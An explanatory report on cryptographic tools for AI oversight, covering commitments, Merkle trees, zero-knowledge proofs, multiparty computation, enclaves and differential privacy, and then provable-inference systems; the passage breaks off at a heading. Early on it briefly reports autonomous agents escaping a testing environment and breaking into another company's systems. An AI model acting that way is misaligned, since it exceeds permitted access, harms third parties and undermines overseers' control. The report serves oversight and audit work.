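# Zero-knowledge proofs, secure computation and structured transparency in AI governance

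## What are these tools, and why would anyone overseeing AI need them?

Zero-knowledge proofs, secure computation and trusted hardware are methods for showing that a computer ran a particular program on particular data, or for getting an agreed result from that data, without handing the data over. Cryptographers worked out most of the underlying ideas between the 1970s and 2009, with private messages, votes and auctions in mind. Researchers in AI governance have taken them up because an outsider, such as a regulator, customer or rival government, may want to check a developer's claim about an AI model when the developer will not reveal the model, data or code needed to check it.

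A modern AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called its weights, and they start out random. During training, software runs the model on many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap. Running the finished model on new input is called inference. Most customers never have the weights of the models they use. They send text to the provider's servers and get text back through an API, a channel for requests from other people's software. Developers guard the weights closely because anyone who copies them has the model.

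An audit is an examination by someone outside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits of the companies with the most capable models. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks would rely on "deep, secure access to non-public information".

Companies have been slow to give that access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the outside scrutiny that followed when autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The evaluation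 group METR had wider access when it studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and it could publish its main conclusions freely. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

The companies have some reason to fear that evaluators who work inside one laboratory could carry what they learn to another. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a person with knowledge of past dealings who said that what a laboratory considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Where they overlap, redacting the intellectual property also removes the evidence the evaluator needs.

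For some purposes, outsiders can manage with an API alone. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of a model's internals they could see. Extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the internals when auditors had to estimate whether a classifier treated two groups differently. But access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer who had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. This second task is difficult for oversight because the party being audited is the one cheating.

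The claims at stake concern which data went into a model, how the model scored in a test, and whether the model tested is the one now answering customers. A model's name may not be enough to establish the last of these. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) analysed 69,600 observations, across six model names over two months, of an identifier that OpenAI attaches to its answers to mark the configuration behind them. None of the names, including dated snapshots, stayed tied to one configuration well enough to serve as a fixed reference. Routine maintenance can explain such changes, but even then nobody can later establish which system an audit's finding was about.

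Some substitutions are less innocent. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the reference weights. Unofficial resellers give more cause for suspicion. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that when two of them were sent requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model, the responses behaved like those of its ordinary chat model. One substitute came within 1.68% of the advertised model on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but fell 11.11% short on a mathematics competition, so a customer who had run only the science test would probably not have noticed the substitution.

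### Integrity and confidentiality

These cases raise two separate concerns, integrity and confidentiality. Integrity means that the computation happened as claimed, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) expresses as Output = Program(Input). Confidentiality means that the inputs, or the program itself, stay secret, and any claim of confidentiality must specify from whom.

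A system can have integrity or confidentiality without the other. A public blockchain is a ledger kept by many computers that each re-run every transaction. It has strong integrity but no confidentiality, since everyone can see everything on it. Conversely, a patient might send a medical question over a perfectly private line to a program that forwards it to an insurance company. Allen and colleagues use this case to show that privacy often depends on integrity, because the patient needs to know which program is at the other end. None of the tools below gives both properties to every party by default.

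### Hashes, commitments and Merkle roots

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length, called its hash. Anyone with the file can quickly recompute the hash, and a slightly different file gives a very different one. Hash functions are useful for security because nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash, or find a file that fits a given hash (Garfinkel, 2021, *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*). For example, a scientist can publish the hash of a result today and the result itself next year, and readers can check that the text existed when the hash was published.

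A hash alone does not always keep data secret. If a file contains only "yes" or "no", anyone can hash both words and see which result matches. A commitment prevents this, typically by hashing the data together with a long random number r that the committer keeps secret: c = H(data, r). The committer can later open the commitment by revealing the data and r so that others can recompute c. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives two properties a commitment must have. It must be hiding, meaning that c reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning that the committer cannot open c to different data. A developer could commit to a model's weights on the day of a safety test, and any weights swapped in later would not match the commitment.

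For a training set, one commitment to the whole collection is clumsy, because opening it exposes every document. Ralph Merkle's solution from the late 1970s is to hash in pairs. With four documents, D1 to D4, the developer computes:

- h1 = H(D1), h2 = H(D2), h3 = H(D3), h4 = H(D4)
- h12 = H(h1, h2) and h34 = H(h3, h4)
- root = H(h12, h34)

The developer publishes only the root. If an inspector later asks for D3, the developer hands over D3, h4 and h12. The inspector hashes D3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the published root. If the developer has changed even a comma in D3, the two won't match. As before, the developer must mix a random number into each document before hashing to keep the other documents private. Doubling the number of documents adds only one hash to what the developer sends, so a collection of about a million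 requires 20 hashes.

A Merkle root commits to a fixed list of documents, but it doesn't show that anyone trained a model on them. Showing that requires a proof about the training computation.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Garfinkel illustrates this with an example in which Alice wants to persuade Bob that two cups hold the same number of balls without telling him the number. She puts a secret number of other balls in a bucket and tells Bob the total it will hold after she adds the balls from either cup. Bob picks a cup at random, Alice pours its balls into the bucket, and Bob counts the total.

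If each cup holds 7 balls and the bucket holds 58, Alice announces 65, and Bob counts 65 whichever cup he picks. He can't work out how many balls were in the cup because he doesn't know how many were in the bucket. If the cups held 7 and 9, no total she announced would be right for both cups, and Bob would catch her half the time. Over twenty rounds, each with a new secret number of balls in the bucket, a cheating Alice would have about one chance in a million of going undetected.

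The game has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof. Alice always passes if she is honest (completeness) and almost never passes if she is dishonest (soundness). Bob learns only that the cups match (zero knowledge).

In practice, these proofs use algebra instead of balls, and they can do without the back-and-forth. A zkSNARK is a short string that the prover publishes once and anyone can check quickly. Strictly, it is an "argument" rather than a proof, because it is sound only against cheating provers with limited computing power, but few people observe the distinction. To use one for inference, the developer first publishes a commitment c to the model's weights. For an input u and an answer y, the zkSNARK then shows that the prover knows weights that open c and that running the model with those weights on u gives y. The verifier sees c, u and y but not the weights. A proof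 of training similarly shows that running a stated training procedure on committed data produces the committed weights. Producing either kind of proof for a large model takes a lot of computation.

A zero-knowledge proof hides information from the verifier, but the prover needs to see all of it unencrypted, so the developer can still read a customer's question. The "zero-knowledge" label can also mislead. Allen and colleagues point out that many blockchain systems with "zk" in their names use only the proofs' short length and don't hide anything. A proof of that kind could leak information about a developer's weights.

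### Multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption

Suppose an auditor will not show its test questions to a developer, who might train the next model on them, and the developer will not show the auditor the model's weights. A zero-knowledge proof alone won't work, because it needs a prover who can see both the questions and the weights. Multiparty computation is a protocol that lets the two run the model on the questions together, with each learning nothing about the other's input beyond what the result implies.

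A sum shows how this can work. Three developers want to publish the total number of security incidents they had in a year, and no one wants to disclose its own figure. The figures are 5, 9 and 2, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. The first developer splits its 5 into three shares by choosing 71 and 12 at random and adding 22, since 71 + 12 + 22 = 105, which ends in 05. The second splits 9 into 40, 33 and 36, and the third splits 2 into 88, 90 and 24. Each keeps one share and sends one to each of the others:

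| | Share of 5 | Share of 9 | Share of 2 | Sum, last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer holds | 71 | 40 | 88 | 99 |
| Second developer holds | 12 | 33 | 90 | 35 |
| Third developer holds | 22 | 36 | 24 | 82 |

They publish the three sums, which add up to 216 (99 + 35 + 82), so the total is 16. Any one share is a random number to whoever receives it. Multiplying shared numbers takes extra rounds of messages, but with addition and multiplication the parties can compute any function.

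The protection fails if too many of the parties pool what they hold. The published result can also reveal a secret. Together, the second and third developers can subtract their own 9 and 2 from the published 16 to find the first developer's 5, and no protocol could stop them, because they need only the total and their own numbers. Ordinary multiparty computation also leaves nothing that a person outside the group could check later. Allen and colleagues describe hybrids, called collaborative zkSNARKs, in which the parties jointly produce a proof that outsiders can check, without any party seeing all the secrets.

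Homomorphic encryption lets one machine compute on data it sees only in encrypted form. The RSA cipher, in its simplest form, allows this for multiplication. It encrypts a number m as m^e, keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number n. Multiplying the encryptions of a and b gives a^e × b^e = (ab)^e, which is the encryption of ab, so the machine can multiply two numbers it cannot read. According to the textbook chapter *ZK in the cryptographic landscape*, schemes could add or multiply but not do both for about thirty years, until Craig Gentry found a fully homomorphic one in 2009. Schemes of this type hide each message with a little random noise, which grows with every operation until the message can no longer be recovered. Gentry solved this by running the decryption procedure itself under encryption, which produces a new, less noisy ciphertext without exposing the message.

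Here the owner of the data knows that the server could not read it (confidentiality) but cannot tell whether the server ran the right program (integrity). To check that, the owner also needs a zero-knowledge proof.

### Enclaves and attestation

An enclave is an isolated region of a processor whose hardware is meant to stop even the machine's operating system from reading or altering what is inside. Most phones use one to protect the data needed to recognise their owner's face or fingerprint. Enclaves are paired with attestation, which lets someone check what code was loaded. In a typical design, the chip holds a signing key that can be traced to its manufacturer. When a program loads, the chip hashes the code and signs the hash along with a random number from the person checking, so that nobody can reuse an old answer. That person verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of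 the code they expected.

An auditor and a developer could each send secrets to the same enclave after confirming that it runs a program both have read. In theory, this provides integrity and confidentiality for both sides. But they have to trust the manufacturer, which could in principle sign a false attestation. The isolation is designed to resist hostile software, so they also have to trust someone to protect the machine from physical tampering.

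### Differential privacy

The trouble with the published 16 remains: a result can betray an input however well the computation guarded it. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on that leak, and the usual way to meet it is to add random noise to the result before publishing. A method M satisfies it at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

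Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε means more privacy. For example, one person's presence changes a count of users who asked a chatbot about suicide by at most 1, so adding noise that averages about 10 in size gives ε = 0.1. Including or removing any one person then changes the probability of any published figure by at most about 10.5%. This noise hardly affects a count in the tens of thousands, but it makes a count of 12 unusable. Each further release from the same data reduces privacy, because the values of ε add up. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the figures are honest, since a company could add the same noise to invented ones.

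Designers therefore combine the tools. Structured transparency means combining them to allow agreed uses of information and prevent others. The tools differ a good deal in what their users must take on trust.

| Tool | What it protects | Whom or what the user must trust | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash, commitment, Merkle root | Data against later change; a commitment also keeps it secret | The hash function, and a reliable public record of when the hash appeared | Can checking a sample of a training run be enough? |
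| Zero-knowledge proof | Integrity of a computation; the prover's secrets from the verifier | The mathematics and the code; in some schemes, also whoever ran the initial setup | How can a developer prove which model gave an answer? Can a developer prove how a model was trained? |
| Multiparty computation | Each party's input from the other parties | Enough of the parties not to collude | Can an auditor test a model when both the model and the test are secret? |
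| Homomorphic encryption | The data owner's input from the machine that computes on it | The encryption, and the server to run the right program | Can an auditor test a model when both the model and the test are secret? |
| Enclave with attestation | Code and data from the machine's owner; integrity of the computation | The chip's manufacturer, and whoever has physical control of the machine | Are trusted enclaves good enough? |
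| Differential privacy | Single records from readers of a published result | Whoever holds the data and adds the noise | How can outsiders study private data without receiving it? |

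## Where did the idea come from, and what is structured transparency?

People admired zero-knowledge proofs and tamper-proof hardware for political reasons long before anyone thought of using them on AI companies. The best known of these admirers were the cypherpunks, a loose group of mostly programmers who met in Silicon Valley in the 1990s and argued on a mailing list about how cryptography could protect people from surveillance. May (1992), one of the founders, posted *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* to the list, explaining that he had written it in mid-1988 and read it aloud at the group's first meeting in September 1992.

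### What the cypherpunks claimed

Timothy May predicted that people would soon trade and sign contracts over computer networks without learning each other's legal names, and that governments would find it much harder to tax and regulate them. The methods he listed included zero-knowledge proofs and public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a shared key. He expected ten more years of faster computers to make these methods "economically feasible and essentially unstoppable". He accepted that criminals would use them too, even to run markets in assassinations, but he did not think this would stop the methods from spreading.

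The claim rests on the fact that encrypting a message takes far less computation than guessing the key. A 128-bit key is a string of 128 random zeros and ones, and there are about 3.4 × 10^38 such strings. A phone can encrypt a message with one in an instant, but a machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. Each extra digit doubles the attacker's work while adding almost nothing to the user's. If the cipher has no flaw and the key stays secret, even a government couldn't buy enough computing power to find the key. "Encryption always wins," May told an interviewer, in a remark that Elon University's collection of early internet predictions dates to 1992.

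In *The Cyphernomicon*, a long guide to the group's ideas, May (1994) likened cryptography to guns, as "an individual's preemptive protection", and counted a preference for technological over legal solutions among the group's core values. He also saw no middle ground between surveillance and freedom.

In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993), Eric Hughes argued that each party to a transaction should learn only what the transaction requires. A shop selling a magazine for cash, for example, does not need the buyer's name. His reason was that people remember their transactions and can talk about them, and he did not want laws to stop them. Hughes did not expect governments or companies to protect privacy out of kindness, hence the slogan "Cypherpunks write code". But he also thought that privacy would spread only as part of a social contract, because it "only extends so far as the cooperation of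 one's fellows".

Encrypted messaging helps two people who both want to keep a message from everyone else. Oversight is harder, because an outsider needs to learn something from data that its owner wants to keep secret. In most proposals for overseeing AI, that owner is a company, and cryptography is meant partly to protect its intellectual property, whereas May hoped cryptography would cut through the "barbed wire around intellectual property".

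### From privacy to oversight

In December 2016 the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, held a workshop on blockchains. The participants included Wei Dai, an early cypherpunk, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain.

An idea posted online that month concerned two rival states, each afraid that the other was ahead in AI. Each would encrypt its best system homomorphically and give it to the other. Both would then run the two encrypted systems on the same freshly generated questions and learn only which did better. The hope was that states would be less likely to act rashly if they had a more accurate picture of each other's strength. One objection was that such computations were extremely slow. A more worrying one was that a state that learned it was ahead might attack while it had the advantage. Arms control also usually limits what each side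 may have, and knowing which system is better doesn't show whether either side is within its limit.

The workshop also prompted a survey of the field, *Recent Developments in Cryptography and Potential Long-Term Consequences* (Garfinkel, 2017). It describes a scheme by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Trask that would let a government agency search for criminals without collecting everyone's data. The agency trains a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to recognise signs of a crime in people's messages. It encrypts the classifier's parameters and sends them to the companies that hold the messages. The companies run the encrypted classifier on their users' data and return the results, which only the agency can decrypt. The agency learns whom the classifier flagged but never sees the messages. The companies don't learn who was flagged or how the classifier works, which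 matters because criminals could easily fool it if the details leaked. Garfinkel compares the scheme to a sniffer dog, which signals that a bag contains drugs without revealing what else is in it.

In his 2021 *Tour*, Garfinkel replaced the homomorphic encryption in this scheme with multiparty computation, which needed less computing power. An independent body would check how often the classifier raised false alarms, and the agency would need a judge's approval to request more data on anyone flagged.

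He also listed several obstacles, of which the accuracy needed for rare crimes may be the hardest to overcome. Suppose 100 people in a country of 10 million are planning attacks, and a classifier catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people. The scheme would also fail wherever end-to-end encryption stops companies from reading their users' messages. The public would have to trust the auditing body, although a zero-knowledge proof could show that the agency was running the classifier the body had approved. The scheme would also be equally effective at enforcing unjust laws.

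Garfinkel also estimated that fully homomorphic encryption made computing roughly a billion times less efficient, and that the best multiparty protocols made training a deep-learning system roughly a thousand times slower. Bidders in a Danish sugar beet auction had used multiparty computation in 2008, but Estonia never adopted a system designed to detect tax fraud without exposing companies' accounts. He concluded that it was premature to expect any of these technologies to matter as much as earlier cryptography had.

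Garfinkel also suspected that regulation would mainly limit the uses that hinder surveillance or weaken the state, so the uses libertarians want most might be the hardest to achieve. Checking on AI companies neither hinders surveillance nor weakens the state, which is some reason to expect governments to be more accepting of it.

### Four problems and five guarantees

Garfinkel and Trask then worked with others on a general framework, published as *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020). In this framework, a system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it. The secret ballot is an ancient example, because everyone learns the result without learning how anyone else voted. If such arrangements can work more widely, May was wrong that there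 is no middle ground between surveillance and freedom.

Structured transparency owes more to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum than to the cypherpunks. In her theory of contextual integrity, people care less about restricting information than about whether it flows appropriately for the setting. A patient expects a diagnosis to reach the specialist but not the patient's employer.

Once someone hands over information, the recipient can do anything with it. Trask and colleagues call this the copy problem, and it is close to what Hughes had noticed about ordinary transactions. *Structured Transparency* (2024), a revised version of the paper, treats the problem as unsolvable and points out that it grows quickly with the number of parties. If n parties pool their data, each has to trust all the others, which makes n(n − 1) trust relationships, or 6 for three parties and 90 for ten.

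Three other problems make this worse. The bundling problem is that one fact often cannot be proved without revealing others. A bar needs to know only that a customer is old enough to drink, but a driving licence also shows the customer's name and address, and a date of birth cut out of the card would prove nothing. The edit problem is that whoever stores a piece of information can alter it before passing it on, as a developer might alter a model after an audit. A trusted third party could inspect everything and report only what matters, but somebody would then have to oversee the inspector, who would know more than anyone else. An evaluator who works inside several competing AI laboratories poses this recursive oversight problem.

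The proposed remedy is to share answers instead of data, since nobody can misuse a copy they never received. The recipient can still pass on the answer itself, so this shrinks the copy problem without removing it. Trask and colleagues divide what is needed into five guarantees, which they illustrate with a letter:

- Input privacy means that people can process information without seeing it, as a postal service carries a sealed envelope.
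- Output privacy means that the recipient cannot work back from the result to other facts about the inputs. A letter writer achieves this by leaving out anything sensitive.
- Input verification means that the recipient can check where the information came from, or some other property of it, as with a signature.
- Output verification means that the recipient can check how others processed the information. An unbroken wax seal shows that nobody tampered with the letter on the way.
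- Flow governance means that everyone with a legitimate stake in the information has an assurance that its agreed use will not change without proper authority. In the analogy, the letter travels in a safe, and only the recipient knows the combination.

Verification with paper records usually reduces privacy, because a tax inspector has to read the accounts to check them. Cryptography can make it possible to check a claim without seeing the records behind it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the customer in the bar could show that a government-signed record puts them over the legal age without revealing even their date of birth.

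### Applying the framework to AI

*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applies the framework to AI, where what needs protecting is often the model itself. Outside researchers could run agreed tests on a model without being able to copy it. Customers could use a public registry to check that their answers came from the version that passed an audit. The maker of a therapy chatbot could confirm that its replies met quality guidelines without reading anyone's conversations.

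Other uses involve sharing control of a model. Organisations that pooled data or computing power to build one could require joint consent for its use. They could also pool safety incident reports, with each reporter staying anonymous but proving that they worked at a particular institution. Bluemke and colleagues saw a need for this when unverified screenshots of Microsoft's Bing Chat, some of them doctored, flooded Twitter. They also take up a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for markets in regulation, in which different groups could submit tests for models to pass. The developer of a school app could then check that the latest version of a model was approved for use with children.

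All of these uses need similar software, so Bluemke and colleagues want it to follow open standards, as the internet does. Otherwise one company could end up owning the software used to oversee AI, or customers relying on one system might be unable to use an audit recorded in another.

These are sketches of what the tools could do, without measurements of the resources they would need. Bluemke and colleagues say APIs solve the copy and bundling problems because the developer keeps the weights. But an API doesn't solve the edit problem, because the developer still controls which model answers. The auditors trained by Goyal and colleagues needed to see a model's internals to catch swapped responses.

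### A secret test of a secret model

Suppose a regulator has 500 secret questions about making biological weapons and wants to know whether a new model answers at least 100 of them correctly. The developer will not reveal the weights, and the regulator will not reveal the questions, which are dangerous in themselves.

| Guarantee | What it requires here | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The developer does not see the questions, and the regulator does not see the weights | Multiparty computation |
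| Output privacy | The result does not give away how the model did on any one question | Differential privacy, or a bare pass or fail with a limit on runs |
| Input verification | The weights and the questions are the ones agreed on | Published commitments to both |
| Output verification | The agreed grading program ran correctly | A zero-knowledge proof that the parties produce jointly |
| Flow governance | No single party can run another test or change the program | A key split among several parties |

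Input verification protects both sides. Without it, the developer could enter a weaker model, or the regulator could replace the approved questions with others meant to expose trade secrets. The joint computation can recompute both commitments from the secret inputs and stop if either doesn't match. This ties the result to one set of weights, but showing that the developer later uses the same weights to serve customers requires a further proof.

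Even a total score can compromise output privacy, because a regulator with unlimited runs could change one question at a time and see whether the total moved. Adding random noise with an average size of 10 correct answers would hide the effect of any one question, at ε = 0.1. But if the noise follows the usual distribution for this purpose, a model that got 98 right would reach the 100 mark about 41% of the time. If someone limits the number of runs, a bare pass or fail needs no noise and reveals at most one bit per run.

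Cryptography can enforce that limit once people have agreed who controls it. *Structured Transparency Continued*, a lesson from the privacy software organisation OpenMined, describes three arrangements for control. Under unilateral control, one party holds the key, and if that party is the regulator, the developer has to trust it completely. Under consensus, everyone must agree, so the developer can veto any test it expects to fail. Under a threshold scheme, a set number of keyholders must agree, such as any two of a regulator, a developer and a university laboratory.

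Splitting a key this way takes only school algebra. To split the number 7 among three parties, choose a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 4x, and give each party one point on it: (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two points determine the line and recover the 7, but a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height. Real schemes do the same with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that one point reveals nothing about the key.

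If the three parties hold the weights in this form, the regulator and the laboratory can run a test that the developer opposes, but they can also combine their points to recover the weights. Raising the threshold to three would prevent this but would also restore the developer's veto. The developer therefore needs a non-mathematical reason to believe that the other two will not collude, such as criminal penalties or a laboratory that is financially independent of the regulator.

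The rules on queries also require human judgment. *Security without Dystopia*, an essay on structured transparency, suggests budgets that cap the number of queries, filters that block intrusive ones, and time windows that seal old records or delay access to sensitive ones. Software can enforce a budget of twenty queries, but people still have to decide whether twenty is the right number, whether an emergency justifies an exception, and what happens to a developer whose model fails.

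Trask and colleagues say that their framework covers only the means of controlling information, and that any "ideal" flow raises the question of whom it is ideal for. A company could study its users under perfect encryption, apply differential privacy to the results, and still use what it learned to manipulate them.

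## How can a developer prove which model gave an answer?

After the secret test described above, the regulator still needs to know that the model answering the public is the one that passed. The developer can show this by attaching a proof of inference to an answer. This is a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced the answer. In 2024, generating such a proof took minutes for a mid-sized model, and it still takes many times more computation than generating the answer.

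### Turning a model into equations

The developer publishes a commitment to the weights once per model. It then runs the model on a request and records the numbers that pass from each layer, or stage of the calculation, to the next. The proof has to show that every recorded number follows correctly from earlier ones.

Proving which model gave an answer is harder with ordinary AI software because it uses floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and are rounded after each operation. The rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the software or with how many requests the server handles at once. Two runs of the same model on the same input can therefore differ slightly. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token depends on all those before it, so one changed token can alter the rest of the answer. *Sable*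 (Solberg, 2026) avoids the problem by rewriting the model to use only whole numbers, with a fixed rule for every rounding.

The prover then expresses each layer as equations over a finite field, which here means arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number p. This makes the random checks described below reliable, but it also allows equations that are false in ordinary arithmetic. If p is 7, then 3 × 4 = 5 is valid, because 12 leaves a remainder of 5. A dishonest prover could use such equations to alter the computation, so the proof must also rule out any number large enough to wrap around. Solberg's prime is about 2.1 billion, and the sums in the model's matrix products stay below about 540 million, which is too small to wrap around.

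### Checking a product without redoing it

Most of the computation in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each entry of the product comes from multiplying a row of the first grid by a column of the second, term by term, and adding up the results. For two n × n grids, the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check someone else's answer that is much faster than redoing the multiplication.

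Suppose a prover claims that AB = C, where

- A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]
- B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]
- C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The checker picks a random column of numbers, say r = (1, 2), and multiplies both sides by it. On the left, Br = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23), and A(Br) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143). On the right, Cr = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143), so the two sides match. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, Cr would have been (63, 145) and the two sides would have differed.

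This check takes 3n² multiplications. For n = 5,120, the width of one model Solberg tested, that is about 79 million instead of 134 billion. A wrong C passes only if its errors cancel. The chance of that is at most 1 in p if the checker draws the entries of r at random from a field of p numbers.

However, the prover must not know r in advance. A cheating prover who knew that r would be (1, 2) could replace 43 and 50 with 41 and 51, since 41 + 2 × 51 is also 143. So the prover has to commit to C before anyone picks r, and every method below depends on the same order.

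Freivalds' test doesn't suit a secret model, because the checker needs all of A, B and C, and one of those grids holds the weights. The sum-check protocol gets by with a single value from each grid. To see how, number the rows and columns 0 and 1, and write each grid as a formula that gives the right entry for those numbers:

- A(x, k) = 1 + 2x + k
- B(k, y) = 5 + 2k + y
- C(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy

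For example, C(1, 1) = 50. The claim that AB = C now becomes

C(x, y) = A(x, 0) × B(0, y) + A(x, 1) × B(1, y).

If the claim is true, the two sides are the same formula, so they agree even at values of x and y that don't correspond to any row or column. The verifier picks x = 2 and y = 3 at random. C(2, 3) is 100, so the prover has to show that the right-hand side also equals 100.

The prover sends a polynomial, g(k) = A(2, k) × B(k, 3) = 2k² + 18k + 40. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100, then picks a random k, say 4, and computes g(4) = 144. The verifier then only has to check that A(2, 4) × B(4, 3) = 9 × 16 = 144. This requires one value of A and one of B, and the prover can open a suitable commitment at just those points.

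If C had contained 51, its formula would have given 106, and the prover would have had to send a false g to make the sum correct. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a random k would almost certainly expose the false one.

Larger grids need one round of this for each binary digit of k, or 13 rounds for a sum of 5,120 terms. In a model, A usually holds the output of earlier steps and B the weights. The verifier checks the leftover value of B against the commitment, and the leftover value of A becomes the next claim to prove, so the proof works backwards, starting at the answer and ending at the prompt. To keep the weights secret, the prover must also use random numbers to mask the values it sends.

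### Lookup tables for the other steps

Some steps, such as rounding a number or turning scores into probabilities, are hard to write as short equations. For these, the prover and verifier agree on a table that pairs every allowed input with its correct output. The prover then shows that every pair it used is in the table.

A method called LogUp does this with fractions. Suppose the table contains 1, 4, 9 and 16, and the prover looked up 4, 9 and 4 again. Then for any number Z,

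1/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9) + 1/(Z − 4) = 2/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9).

The left side has one fraction for each lookup. The right side has one for each table entry that the prover used, multiplied by the number of times it was used. If 5 is not in the table, looking it up would put 1/(Z − 5) on the left with nothing to match it on the right, and comparing the two sides at a random Z would almost certainly reveal the difference. In practice each entry is an input-output pair, combined into the single value input + β × output, where β is a random number.

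Wrapping around could also let a prover hide a false lookup by repeating it p times, because p copies of the same fraction add up to zero in arithmetic modulo p. This is a realistic worry, since Solberg used about 720 billion lookups, more than 300 times p, to prove 16,384 tokens on a model with 32 billion weights. Sable therefore splits the lookups into batches, each smaller than p.

### Removing the conversation

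So far the verifier has had to be present to supply random numbers. The Fiat–Shamir transform removes this need by having the prover hash everything it has already sent and use the hash as the next random number. The prover can't easily tailor a message to the number, because changing the message changes the number. The result is a file anyone can check later by recomputing the hashes and repeating the verifier's checks.

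However, a prover working alone can keep trying slightly different messages until it gets a lucky number, whereas a live verifier would notice the failed attempts. The chance of success on each try must therefore be tiny. Solberg puts it at 2^−103 for Sable, or about 1 in 10^31, assuming that the hash function behaves as it should and the software has no flaws.

### From zkLLM to FlashProve

In 2024, ZKML translated models into circuits for a general-purpose proof system. zkLLM, from the same year, was designed for language models and used sum-check for the matrix products and lookups for most of the other steps. It took over 13 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues then proved both kinds of step more efficiently, but they tested their methods on GPT-2, which has only 124 million weights.

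On 2 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, which it describes in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Its researchers built it with colleagues at universities and at StarkWare, a company that makes proof systems for blockchains. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights. Solberg compares it with zkLLM and Sable, dividing the proving time by the number of tokens and the number of weights that each token uses:

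| System | Weights in the model | Tokens proved together | Proving time | Picoseconds per weight and token | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 seconds on an A100 | 30.2 | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 16 billion used per token | 24 × 1,024 | 223 seconds on an H100 | 0.56 | Yes |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds on an RTX PRO 6000 | 0.69 | No |

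By this measure FlashProve is about 54 times as fast as zkLLM, although some of the gain comes from a newer GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models). The gain on Maverick itself is far larger. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, which makes it more than 5,000 times as fast.

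Much of this speed comes from the design of Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many parts. FlashProve's work is proportional to the number of weights a token uses, not to the full 400 billion. It also feeds the weights to the GPU in pieces from main memory, so it can run on one GPU with 80 GB of its own memory if the machine has about 290 GB of main memory.

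The initial commitment takes about 39 minutes. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that proving a batch of 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each takes 221 to 226 seconds. Proving one such request alone takes about a minute, at 17 tokens a second. Each proof is 18.8 MB, several thousand times the size of the text it concerns. Checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, and requires neither a GPU nor the weights.

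A developer could shrink the proofs with recursion, which means proving that a verifier accepted an earlier, longer proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system that proves small pieces of a model and merges the proofs into one, whose size doesn't depend on the size of the model.

### How far to trust FlashProve

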